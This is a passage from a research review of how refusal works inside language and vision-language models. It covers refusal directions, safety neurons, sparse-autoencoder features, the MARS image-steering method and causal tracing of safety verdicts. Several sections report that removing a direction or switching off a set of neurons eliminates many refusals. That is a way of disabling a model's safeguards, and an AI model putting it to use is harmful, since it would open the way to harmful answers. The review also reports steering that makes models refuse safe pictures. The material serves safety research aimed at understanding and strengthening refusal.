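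The directions did change the wording of refusals. A judge model classified the reasons Gemma gave for refusing a set of harmful requests. Every refusal cited the model's limitations with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and harm with a general safety direction. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where harm was the most common reason with nine of the 11 directions.

By contrast, removing a single set's direction eliminated at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama on a test that combined all 11 kinds of refusal. In Qwen, the figure ranged from 1% to 74%. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all the sets eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models.

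Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The paper's text describes a collapse in safety-related refusals when the general safety direction is removed, but its results table shows a reduction of only 1.8% in Gemma across the combined test. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, removing a direction calculated from harmful requests eliminated most refusals in the same Gemma model. The difference may come partly from how the two teams chose their directions. The language researchers tried many candidates and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

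### How different directions can have the same effect

Two directions can be far from parallel and still contain a common part. Suppose that each set's direction is the sum of a shared component c, which makes the model refuse, and a component s that is specific to the set and affects the wording:

$$r_k = c + s_k$$

If all the components are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the cosine between any two directions is

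$$\cos(r_j, r_k) = \frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + |s|^2} = 0.5$$

This is in the middle of the range measured in Gemma. Adding any of the directions moves the model equally far along c, so refusals rise by the same amount, though the wording varies.

Because the shared component c makes up only part of each direction, removing one direction leaves half of c in place, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. Averaging 11 such directions makes the components specific to each one much smaller relative to c, so removing the average leaves only a twelfth of c. The same structure could explain both why all 11 directions had similar effects when added and why only the mixed direction had a large effect when removed.

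The cosines are poor evidence for a shared component because most of the directions start from the same harmless-prompt average. If that average and the averages for two sets of refused prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5 whether or not they have anything to do with refusal.

Directions can also look similar because the model's internal states vary along few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the internal states of four chat models varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions just before the answer begins, compared with more than 30 elsewhere in the prompt. In three of the models, two directions at that position would need a cosine of between 0.41 and 0.51, depending on the model, to stand out from chance. Gemma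 was not among the models tested, but the finding suggests that a cosine of 0.5 may be no more than chance would produce.

Better evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into a few active features out of thousands. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used them to find the features most responsible for refusing each of seven kinds of harm in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of these features in Gemma and ten in Llama were shared by all seven kinds of harm.

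Suppressing the common features led to more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to one kind of harm, even when the researchers tested that same kind of harm. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the specific features represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and activate the common features, which produce the refusal.

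A further test supports this order. Weakening features that respond to harm suppressed the refusal features at a rate of 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when random features were weakened. This fits the idea that models recognize different kinds of harm separately but refuse them through a shared mechanism, as the earlier results suggested for languages.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported a large common core of features across its 11 sets. For each set, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Almost 900 of the top 1,000 were the same in all 11 sets. But the steering experiments needed only ten features per set, so many of the shared features may have little influence on refusal.

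### Removing the features for one kind of refusal

If refusals share a core, removing the features for one kind should usually weaken others. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found an apparent exception. They compared harmful requests with self-reference prompts, which ask the model to reveal its own instructions or safety rules. They then removed the features most closely associated with each type of prompt from a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

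| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no such effect. The table suggests two largely separate mechanisms, but it relies on a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. After the removal, this classifier counted 11 refusals in the answers to 20 harmful test prompts, while a judge model counted 14 (70%) and classed another 5% as evasions.

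The effect on self-reference prompts depends even more on the method. The judge classed 65% of answers as refusals and 35% as evasions before removal, compared with 40% refusals, 50% evasions and 10% other answers afterward. The model mostly still withheld the information but stopped using standard refusal phrases. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by 0.20 for self-reference prompts, which could not be distinguished from no change. It clearly rose for harmful requests, by 0.85.

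The separation also weakened in later layers. Removing the harm features at layer 31 of 42 raised compliance by 0.75 for harmful requests and by 0.65 for self-reference prompts, although the uncertainty was large. Khindkar and Povarova think that the two mechanisms are separate and that the late layers produce the language of refusal. They considered the alternative that two recognition steps feed a common refusal step, but thought it less likely because the two groups of features took effect at different depths. However, a common step would be expected to produce the late overlap, and 10 to 20 prompts per category are too few to decide between the two explanations.

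In another experiment, they added the direction for harmful requests to self-reference prompts. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Adding random directions gave at most 2.2. The list of phrases included "I cannot provide", so part of the rise may only reflect more formal refusals. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording.

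These findings narrow the dispute over whether refusal has one direction or several. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction can control refusal of harmful requests, but not that it is the only one. Khindkar and Povarova cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which several independent directions each controlled refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them, so a cosine near zero between two directions does not establish that their mechanisms are separate.

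### From text to images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini tested whether a direction calculated only from text also works on images. They point out that if it does, developers could strengthen refusal of harmful images without collecting any. They started from 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions.

They then asked three vision-language models to describe safe and unsafe pictures, and steered the models with the formula

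$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

Here h is the model's state, d is the text refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. The product h · d measures how far the state lies along the direction. Steering pushes the state towards refusal when this product is positive and towards acceptance when it is negative. The method therefore amplifies whatever tendency the state already has, unlike adding the direction to every request.

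At most layers, the steered models refused more of the unsafe pictures than the safe ones, so the text direction carries some information about harm in images. But they often refused safe pictures too. In the worst case, steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B made the model refuse 96.4% of them.

This happened because any picture produces a component along the text refusal direction in Gemma 3, and steering amplified that component for safe and unsafe pictures alike. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 had the same problem to a lesser degree. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe pictures, so this component does not normally make it refuse. The position of a model's internal state along the text direction therefore does not by itself determine whether the model refuses an image.

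### Re-centring with coloured images

To remove that component, D'Incà and colleagues re-centred the states by subtracting the average for plain, randomly coloured images, which pass through the same encoder and projector as any other picture but show nothing harmful:

$$\mu^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{(\ell)}(I_i), \qquad \hat{h}^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}$$

Here I₁ to I_N are the coloured images and ℓ is the layer.

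In an invented example, the coloured images average 5 along the refusal direction, while a holiday photograph scores 4.5 and a violent picture scores 6.5. Steering without re-centring would push both pictures strongly towards refusal. Subtracting the average gives the photograph −0.5 and the violent picture 1.5, so only the violent picture points towards refusal. In the real experiments, 8 coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

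The full method is called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It works in four steps:

1. It calculates the refusal direction from text and chooses a layer using text and the coloured images.
2. It subtracts the average for coloured images from the state for a new request.
3. If the result does not point towards refusal, it leaves the model alone.
4. Otherwise, it pushes the state towards refusal. The size of the push is the distance from the re-centred state to the nearer of two averages, one for refused texts and one for accepted texts.

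The limit on the push is meant to keep the state within the model's normal range. During the answer, MARS steers only the first token, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

### Results for images and video

D'Incà and colleagues tested the method on five models with about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. The table gives the shares of safe and unsafe pictures that the models refused to describe. The last column gives d′, which measures how well refusals separate unsafe pictures from safe ones. It is calculated from the refusal rates for the original model, steering without re-centring and full MARS.

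| Model | Original: safe, unsafe | Without re-centring: safe, unsafe | Full MARS: safe, unsafe | d′ in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1%, 18.2% | 4.0%, 26.4% | 1.3%, 43.3% | 2.2, 1.1, 2.1 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1%, 0.2% | 99.2%, 97.1% | 7.3%, 68.1% | 0.2, −0.5, 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5%, 11.2% | 63.9%, 72.8% | 10.3%, 70.4% | 1.4, 0.3, 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1%, 14.2% | 14.8%, 97.9% | 2.2%, 78.5% | 2.0, 3.1, 2.8 |
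| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1%, 22.9% | 5.3%, 66.4% | 0.6%, 51.1% | 2.3, 2.0, 2.5 |

MARS increased refusal of unsafe pictures in all five models, but not always for the same reason. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, d′ hardly changed, so the method mainly lowered the threshold for refusing. The d′ values are approximate because the original models refused so few safe pictures. Molmo2 originally refused almost no pictures, safe or unsafe, and MARS made it refuse 68.1% of the unsafe ones and 7.3% of the safe ones. Its internal states must already have distinguished many of the unsafe pictures from safe ones along a direction calculated from text, although its answers did not show this.

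Re-centring was essential in Molmo2 and InternVL3.5, which refused most safe pictures without it. In Qwen3-VL, steering separated safe from unsafe pictures slightly better without re-centring, which mainly reduced refusals overall. Images therefore shift some models towards refusal more than others, and the effects of a blank image also varied between models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

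These figures are refusal rates, which the researchers counted by matching stock phrases, not violation rates. MARS also increased refusals on tests that combine harmful images with requests for instructions, for example from 17.9% to 59.2% in Gemma 3 and from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL. Four of the models kept their accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions about images, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

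The method worked to some extent even in LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose text safeguards are weak. That model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, but a direction calculated from those 33 refusals raised its refusal rate for unsafe pictures by 28 percentage points. Since a direction calculated from few refusals can still work, a shortage of refusals may not fully explain the Bashkir result.

For video, the researchers used 2,264 pairs of a harmful clip and a request that sounds harmless.

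| Model | Refused, original | Refused, with MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 8B | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.2% | 78.2% |

The Molmo2 figure is uncertain by about a point because the paper's breakdown by category gives 67.8% instead of 69.2%. The text direction raised InternVL3.5's refusal rate only slightly, while a rival method trained on multimodal safety data raised it to 76.9%. The video results include no comparison with harmless clips, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from recognising harm and how much from a general readiness to refuse videos.

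### What a shared direction leaves open

Even if steering along a direction changes refusal on every kind of input, the model's ordinary refusals may not depend on that direction.

This limit applies especially to the image results, because MARS only strengthens refusal. The text direction can make a model refuse harmful images, and in several models it helps distinguish them from harmless ones. To show that the models' own refusals of images depend on this direction, researchers would need to remove it and check whether those refusals disappear, as the language researchers did. D'Incà and colleagues also tested transfer only from text to images and video. Transfer from images or video to text might be weaker, as it was from Bashkir to English.

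Removing a direction can show that refusal depends on it without showing what information the refusal is based on. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3, a text model, by swapping parts of its internal representation of moral content between 42 pairs of matched requests and measuring how far its decisions changed as a result. Swapping larger parts changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single direction for harm could produce. About three-quarters of the information that drove refusal lay outside the moral representation.

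A less direct comparison suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on moral content more broadly. Different models can therefore base refusals on different information, even if removing one direction from each stops them all from refusing. A single model could likewise use different information to refuse text and image requests. Swapping internal states between a written request and a matched request that contains an image would test this.

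## Locating the parts of a vision-language model that produce refusal

The MARS experiments did not establish whether models depend on the text refusal direction when they refuse images on their own. Two studies from the second half of 2026 come closer to answering this by intervening on smaller parts of the model. One searched for individual neurons that cause refusal and switched them off. The other traced information about a hazard from the input to the model's judgement.

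Earlier work had suggested that images fail to activate a safeguard that models already have. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported that images and text with the same meaning produce poorly matched states in the layers that activate the safeguard. Adding the text's states to the image's states in those layers made the models safer. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a few attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input, detect malicious prompts. Switching them off led to more harmful answers. In August 2026, Li and colleagues compared text and images at the level of single neurons.

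### Separating harmful text from harmful images

Li and colleagues studied ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used 900 harmful and 900 harmless written requests to find neurons involved in refusing text.

The effect of an image is harder to isolate, because the accompanying question often reveals the harm. The researchers therefore paired 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures with the same question, which asked the model to list the steps of the activity shown. Any difference in the model's response then had to come from the picture.

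They measured refusal on a separate set of 472 harmful requests. For each request, they paired each of three texts (the harmful request, an unrelated harmless request and the neutral question about steps) with each of eight image conditions. The table gives refusal rates, as judged by GPT-4o, for five of the 24 combinations.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Harmless text, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, picture of the written request |
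|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 24.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
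| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. When the text was harmful, adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by at most five percentage points in seven of the ten models. But the study used only requests that at least eight of the models had refused as plain text, so most rates started near 100% and could hardly rise. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues, who dispute the conclusion, found larger effects from a blank image.

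The low refusal rates for harmless text are also only weak evidence that models ignore harmful pictures, because the request had nothing to do with the picture and answering it was usually the right response. Harmless photographs also raised refusal rates. Gemma-4-31B refused 1.8% of the harmless requests without an image, 19.2% with a harmless photograph and 17.4% with a harmful picture.

With the neutral question, nine of the ten models refused between 51% and 93% of the harmful pictures, so a picture can trigger refusal without any harmful wording. The models refused more often when the picture showed the harmful request in writing. Part of this gap may arise because the purpose is explicit in a written request but can be unclear in a picture.

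### Searching for safety neurons

In this study, a neuron is a single number that one of the model's components calculates at a particular layer, and each model has about a million of them. Li and colleagues looked for neurons whose values differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They found around 2,000 candidates per model.

They then tested up to 500 of the strongest candidates for cause and effect. They held each neuron at its average value on harmless requests, as if the input had been safe, and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its answer with a refusal. To allow for the small disturbance that changing any neuron causes, they did the same with 300 control neurons and calculated

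$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here ΔP̄ is the average fall in the probability of refusal over 250 harmful inputs, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that fall among the control neurons. For example, if holding one neuron lowers the probability by 0.02, and the control neurons average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.004, Z is 4.75. The researchers counted a neuron as a safety neuron only if its effect was too large to explain by chance, given how many neurons they tested.

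They ran the whole search three times to expose backup neurons. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set of text neurons. In total, the search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of all neurons on average. The same search with images found 0 to 9, although it covered an extra type of component.

### Switching the neurons off

The next table shows how switching off each set affected refusals. The figures for harmful text are averages over all eight image conditions, so most of these requests came with an image, but the text always stated the harm. The transfer ratios, from harmful text to harmful pictures, are calculated from the paper's refusal rates.

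| Model | Text / image neurons | Harmful text, text neurons off | Harmful picture, text neurons off | Transfer ratio | Harmful picture, image neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% | 0.34 | +6.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% | 0.30 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3% → 87.2% | 89.2% → 74.7% | 1.31 | +7.0 |
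| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0% → 70.0% | 88.7% → 63.1% | 0.95 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% | 4.09 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9% → 57.9% | 50.8% → 41.6% | 0.23 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 88.3% → 45.2% | 57.8% → 44.2% | 0.32 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 89.3% → 40.4% | 55.4% → 31.1% | 0.50 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% | 0.99 | – |
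| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% | 0.00 | – |

Switching off the text neurons cut refusals by an average of 43 percentage points for harmful text and 20 points for harmful pictures with the neutral question. The 20-point drop is direct evidence that removing a safeguard can carry over from text to images, because the researchers chose these neurons using text alone and the question in the picture test contained no sign of harm. If the models refused pictures through entirely separate parts, switching off the text neurons should not have affected those refusals.

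General damage to the models does not explain the result. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models for which the researchers have results.

The individual ratios are less reliable than the average effect. Qwen3.5-9B's ratio of 4.09 is high mainly because refusals of harmful text barely fell, and the ratio is only about 1.2 when calculated in log odds. GLM refused so few harmful pictures to begin with that switching off the neurons could hardly reduce its refusals.

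On average, the models lost about 30% of their refusals of harmful pictures and 47% of their refusals of harmful text. The remaining picture refusals could come from a separate mechanism. They could equally come from parts of a shared mechanism that the search missed, since more than half of the text refusals also remained.

Switching off a neuron can also remove the usual wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. To check for this, Li and colleagues divided the drop in refusals measured by GPT-4o by the drop measured with a list of stock phrases. On the 472 harmful requests without images, the ratio was 1.12 for Qwen3-VL-2B but 0.09 for Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly kept refusing in other words. The figures in the table come from GPT-4o, so a change in wording alone should not produce them.

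### Why the search found so few image neurons

Switching off the image neurons had no consistent effect on refusals of harmful pictures, which rose in six models and fell in two. However, it cut refusals by between 3 and 40 points on pictures from the collection in which the researchers had found the neurons. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in that collection, so the neurons may respond to features peculiar to that dataset.

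The low count is still puzzling, because the image search should have found at least some of the text neurons, which together clearly affect refusal of harmful pictures. Perhaps pictures activate each of these neurons only weakly, so that switching off any one of them changes too little to pass the test. The count of 0 to 9 would then include only neurons with a large individual effect, and the search could miss a mechanism shared with text. Gemma-4-31B fits this explanation, since it refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search collection but none of its neurons passed the test.

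A less strict method does find a large overlap. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, ranked neurons by how strongly they acted on harmful inputs, took the top 3% in each layer and discarded those that also ranked highly on harmless inputs. They did this in ten languages, separately for inputs whose harm lay mainly in the text and inputs whose harm lay mainly in the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text and image sets shared about 70% to 80% of their neurons within each language.

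This method does not test neurons one at a time, so many of the shared ones may have little influence on refusal. But switching them off as a group raised the violation rate from 19.6% to 58.4% when the harm was mainly in the text, and from 30.7% to 51.2% when it was mainly in the image. Switching off random neurons had little effect on the rate for text and slightly lowered the rate for images.

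Shi and colleagues also report that training the neurons found for text harms reduced image violations by 45%, and that training those found for image harms reduced text violations by 60%. This is weaker evidence of shared neurons, because training can apparently build a safeguard almost anywhere, regardless of where the original one was. In another of their experiments, training random neurons cut image violations to 7.7%, almost as low as the 6.2% reached by training the safety neurons.

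### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also claim that text safety is concentrated in about 5 directions in the model's internal states, while image safety needs at least 50. They ranked directions by how well each separated states for harmful inputs from states for harmless ones, removed the highest-ranked ones, and counted refusals by matching stock phrases. The table compares the resulting change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

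| Directions removed | Text, highest-ranked | Text, random | Images, highest-ranked | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect on text levels off after about five directions, but at a very low level. With up to 100 directions, it never exceeded the effect of random directions by more than 5 points. Switching off 105 neurons in the same model cut refusals of harmful text by 17 to 72 points, depending on the test set. Text refusals must therefore depend on something that the ranked directions largely missed, and the effect may have levelled off early only because the method was poor at finding it.

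The image results do not support the claim either once the effect of random directions is subtracted. Removing one direction lowered refusals by a net 25 points and removing 50 lowered them by a net 28, so almost all the measurable effect came from a single direction.

Three other models showed larger image effects with 50 directions than with 5, but the researchers have no comparison with random directions for them. In Qwen2.5-VL, the effect of random directions alone grew by 14 points between 5 and 50 directions. Similar growth could explain most of the increases of 9 points in Qwen3-VL-32B and 15 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, though the 35-point increase in Qwen3-VL-2B is harder to explain this way.

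GLM gives the strongest evidence that text safety is concentrated in a few directions, since removing five of them cut its text refusals by 48 points. That result also lacks a comparison with removing random directions, and GLM refused too few images for the effect on image refusals to be measured. The contrast between 5 and 50 depends on this analysis, but the neuron results are independent of it.

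### Pairs that differ in one word or one region

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (October 2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues built 117 pairs of almost identical inputs, one safe and one unsafe, which let them compare the model's internal states position by position.

In 57 pairs, the picture is the same and one word of the request differs. For example, a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge comes with a question about standing behind the railing in one version and beyond it in the other. In the remaining 60, the request is the same and one small region of the picture differs, such as the colour of a traffic light. Every picture and request is harmless by itself, and only the combination can be dangerous.

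The researchers told the models to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. For the image pairs, they also asked a factual question about the edited region, such as whether the light was red.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B each answered the factual question correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged the safety of both correctly in only 15 to 28. Together, they judged an unsafe picture to be safe 78 times. In 61 of these cases, the model had answered the factual question correctly, so most failures happened after it had detected the hazard. In 54 of the 61, the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe picture, so a habit of answering "Yes" does not explain the correct factual answers.

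### Three stages on the way to a verdict

To trace the verdict, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied internal states from the safe version of a pair into the model while it processed the unsafe version. They measured how much of the safe verdict came back:

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}_{\text{unsafe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

P is the probability that the model answers that the input is safe, and the tilde marks its value after copying. If P is 90% for the safe version, 10% for the unsafe version and 70% for the unsafe version after copying, R is 0.75. A high R means that the copied states carry most of the information behind the verdict.

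In the early layers, that information is located where the two inputs differ. Copying the changed word restored almost all of the safe verdict, and copying the edited region of a picture restored 34% to 57% of it on average. Copying the same number of positions elsewhere in the picture restored at most 2%.

In the middle layers, the information moves to the text that follows the changed word or the picture. This text is identical in both versions, so the model's internal representation of it can differ only because of what came before.

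The verdict then depends on the final token, the last position before the answer. Copying that token's state had almost no effect before a certain layer, but restored 91% to 96% of the verdict from that layer on. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues call this the handoff layer.

| Model | Layers in total | Handoff, changed word | Handoff, changed picture | Handoff, factual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
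| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Information about the hazard in the picture reaches the verdict mainly through the text between the picture and the final token. When the researchers stopped the text after the picture from drawing on it, only 24% to 56% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained, compared with at least 92% when they stopped the final token from drawing on the picture directly.

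The models process words and pictures in the same stages at nearly the same depth, but they also process the factual question this way, and it has nothing to do with safety. These stages are apparently how the models answer yes-or-no questions in general, so they are not by themselves evidence that words and pictures share a safeguard.

### One direction for text and image evidence

The better evidence is the direction in which the final token's state moves. At the handoff layer, the researchers calculated the average difference in that state between safe and unsafe versions, once for the text pairs and once for the image pairs. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three models, about as close as directions from two random halves of the same kind of pair. The direction for the factual question differed from the safety direction for images, with cosine similarities of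 −0.03 to −0.46.

Adding the direction from image pairs to the model's state changed its verdict on text pairs, and adding the direction from text pairs changed its verdict on image pairs. Removing the direction from five layers around the handoff erased at least 72% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions erased at most 8%. Each removal test used the direction from the same kind of pair it was tested on, but the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so removing the other one would probably have had a similar effect.

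The direction might have represented the word "Yes" rather than safety. To check, the researchers reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction still pushed the verdict towards safe in all 65 pairs tested in Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 in Gemma-3. The researchers excluded InternVL3 from this test because it could not follow the reversed instruction well enough.

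These findings rest on a small number of pairs because the tracing works only where the model judges both versions correctly, which left 15 image pairs for InternVL3. The main results for text held on 46 new pairs that the researchers wrote after finalizing their methods. Two newer models had the same three stages, though in one of them, Muse-Glimmer-30B, the text and image directions were somewhat less alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.83.

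### Where the hazard gets lost

In 59 of the 61 cases in which a model identified a hazard but missed the danger, it had also judged the matching safe picture to be safe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used these 59 cases to find where the models failed. The internal states in the edited region of the picture changed as much as in correctly judged pairs, but those in the text after the picture changed only 9% to 20% as much. When the question was factual, the states in the same text changed 75% to 85% as much. The models could thus pass the information on for factual questions, but mostly failed to do so when judging safety.

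In these cases, attention from the text after the picture to the edited region was also weaker. The researchers therefore strengthened that text's attention to the tenth of the picture that would push the model most towards an "unsafe" verdict. The table compares this remedy with simpler changes, using settings chosen on one half of the pairs and tested on the other.

| Change to the model | Image pairs judged correctly, of 180 | Missed hazards recovered, of 59 |
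|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – |
| More attention to selected parts of the picture | 93 | 32 |
| Same increase for random parts | 74 | 14 |
| More attention to the whole picture | 77 | 12 |
| Lower threshold for "unsafe" | 78 | 18 |
| Steering towards "unsafe" | 66 | 14 |

The most important comparison is with a lower threshold for calling a picture unsafe, because a model that calls everything unsafe would recover every hazard. The lower threshold produced 12 new false alarms on 142 safe pictures and the remedy produced 15, but the remedy recovered almost twice as many hazards. The remedy also improved how well the models separated safe from unsafe pictures, although only slightly in Gemma-3. The same increase in attention in later layers recovered only one hazard, which supports the diagnosis that the loss happens earlier, between the picture and the text after it.

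The remedy also worked without adjustment on MSSBench, an existing test with 600 pairs. The number of correct pairs rose from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3, but the number of safe pictures that Gemma-3 judged unsafe also rose, from 60 to 95.

### A shared decision that images reach weakly

The two studies' findings seem to conflict: Li and colleagues found many safety neurons for text and hardly any for images, while Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found one direction that serves both. Both findings could hold if text and images lead to a common decision late in the backbone, but evidence of harm in an image often doesn't reach that point. That would explain why switching off text safety neurons also weakens refusal of images, but to a lesser extent.

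It would also explain the shortage of image neurons. Li and colleagues read each neuron at the last position of the input and did not examine how attention carries information between positions, which is the step where the tracing study found that most hazards disappear. A search at the last position could find the shared decision but would miss a weak connection leading to it.

Other work on ordinary answers supports this. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm but only 53.3% when the picture supplied it. The researchers then read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 63%, the model had responded to the dangerous element without treating it as a safety risk, and in the rest it had apparently failed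 to detect the element.

Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers most involved in refusal. Harmful words received 16% of the attention to the text, while harmful parts of the picture received 3% of the attention to the picture. These shares are hard to compare because one word takes up a much larger share of a short request than a small object does of a picture. The tracing study corrected for size by comparing the attention a region received with its share of the picture, so its evidence on this point is stronger.

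In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues took the difference between the model's states for harmful text that it refused and its states for dangerous combinations that it answered. Adding this difference to the states for dangerous combinations made the model more likely to refuse them. It often made the model more likely to refuse harmless inputs too, but the effect on dangerous inputs was much larger at some layers just before the refusal layers. A signal taken partly from text can therefore trigger refusal of a hazard in a picture without simply making the model refuse everything.

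*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that models declined to answer questions about pictures even when they had the visual information. Suppressing the refusal direction in three models restored answers that generally fitted the picture, so the refusal step had determined whether that information appeared in the answer.

### Refusing and judging

The reconciliation is incomplete because the two main studies measured different things. Li and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, while Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues recorded one-word safety judgements, mostly about everyday dangers such as a cracked helmet or a mouldy apple. These judgements may not predict refusals, because a model can judge a request to be unsafe and still answer it.

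The verdict direction may be closer to recognising harm than to refusing, since *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* linked yes-or-no answers about harm to the harmfulness direction. If so, text and images would share both the late judgement of harm and the late decision to refuse, and only the earlier stages that carry evidence to those steps would be separate. The hypothesis of shared refusal with separate recognition assumes more separation than this.

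Both teams studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they could switch off its 105 text neurons and ask it for safety judgements to check whether the two steps use the same components. Other researchers would first have to find the neurons again, because Li and colleagues withheld the list to prevent misuse.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues connected the verdict to ordinary behaviour in one experiment. They removed the safety instruction, let the models answer normally and steered them towards "unsafe" with the direction from the text pairs. The share of answers that warned of a risk rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, compared with 46–48% for random directions. The judge model counted refusals on safety grounds as warnings, so the rise does not show how many requests the models declined. The percentages also combine results for safe and unsafe pictures, so it is unclear whether the models became better at spotting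 danger or just more inclined to warn.

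## What the transfer pattern implies for defences

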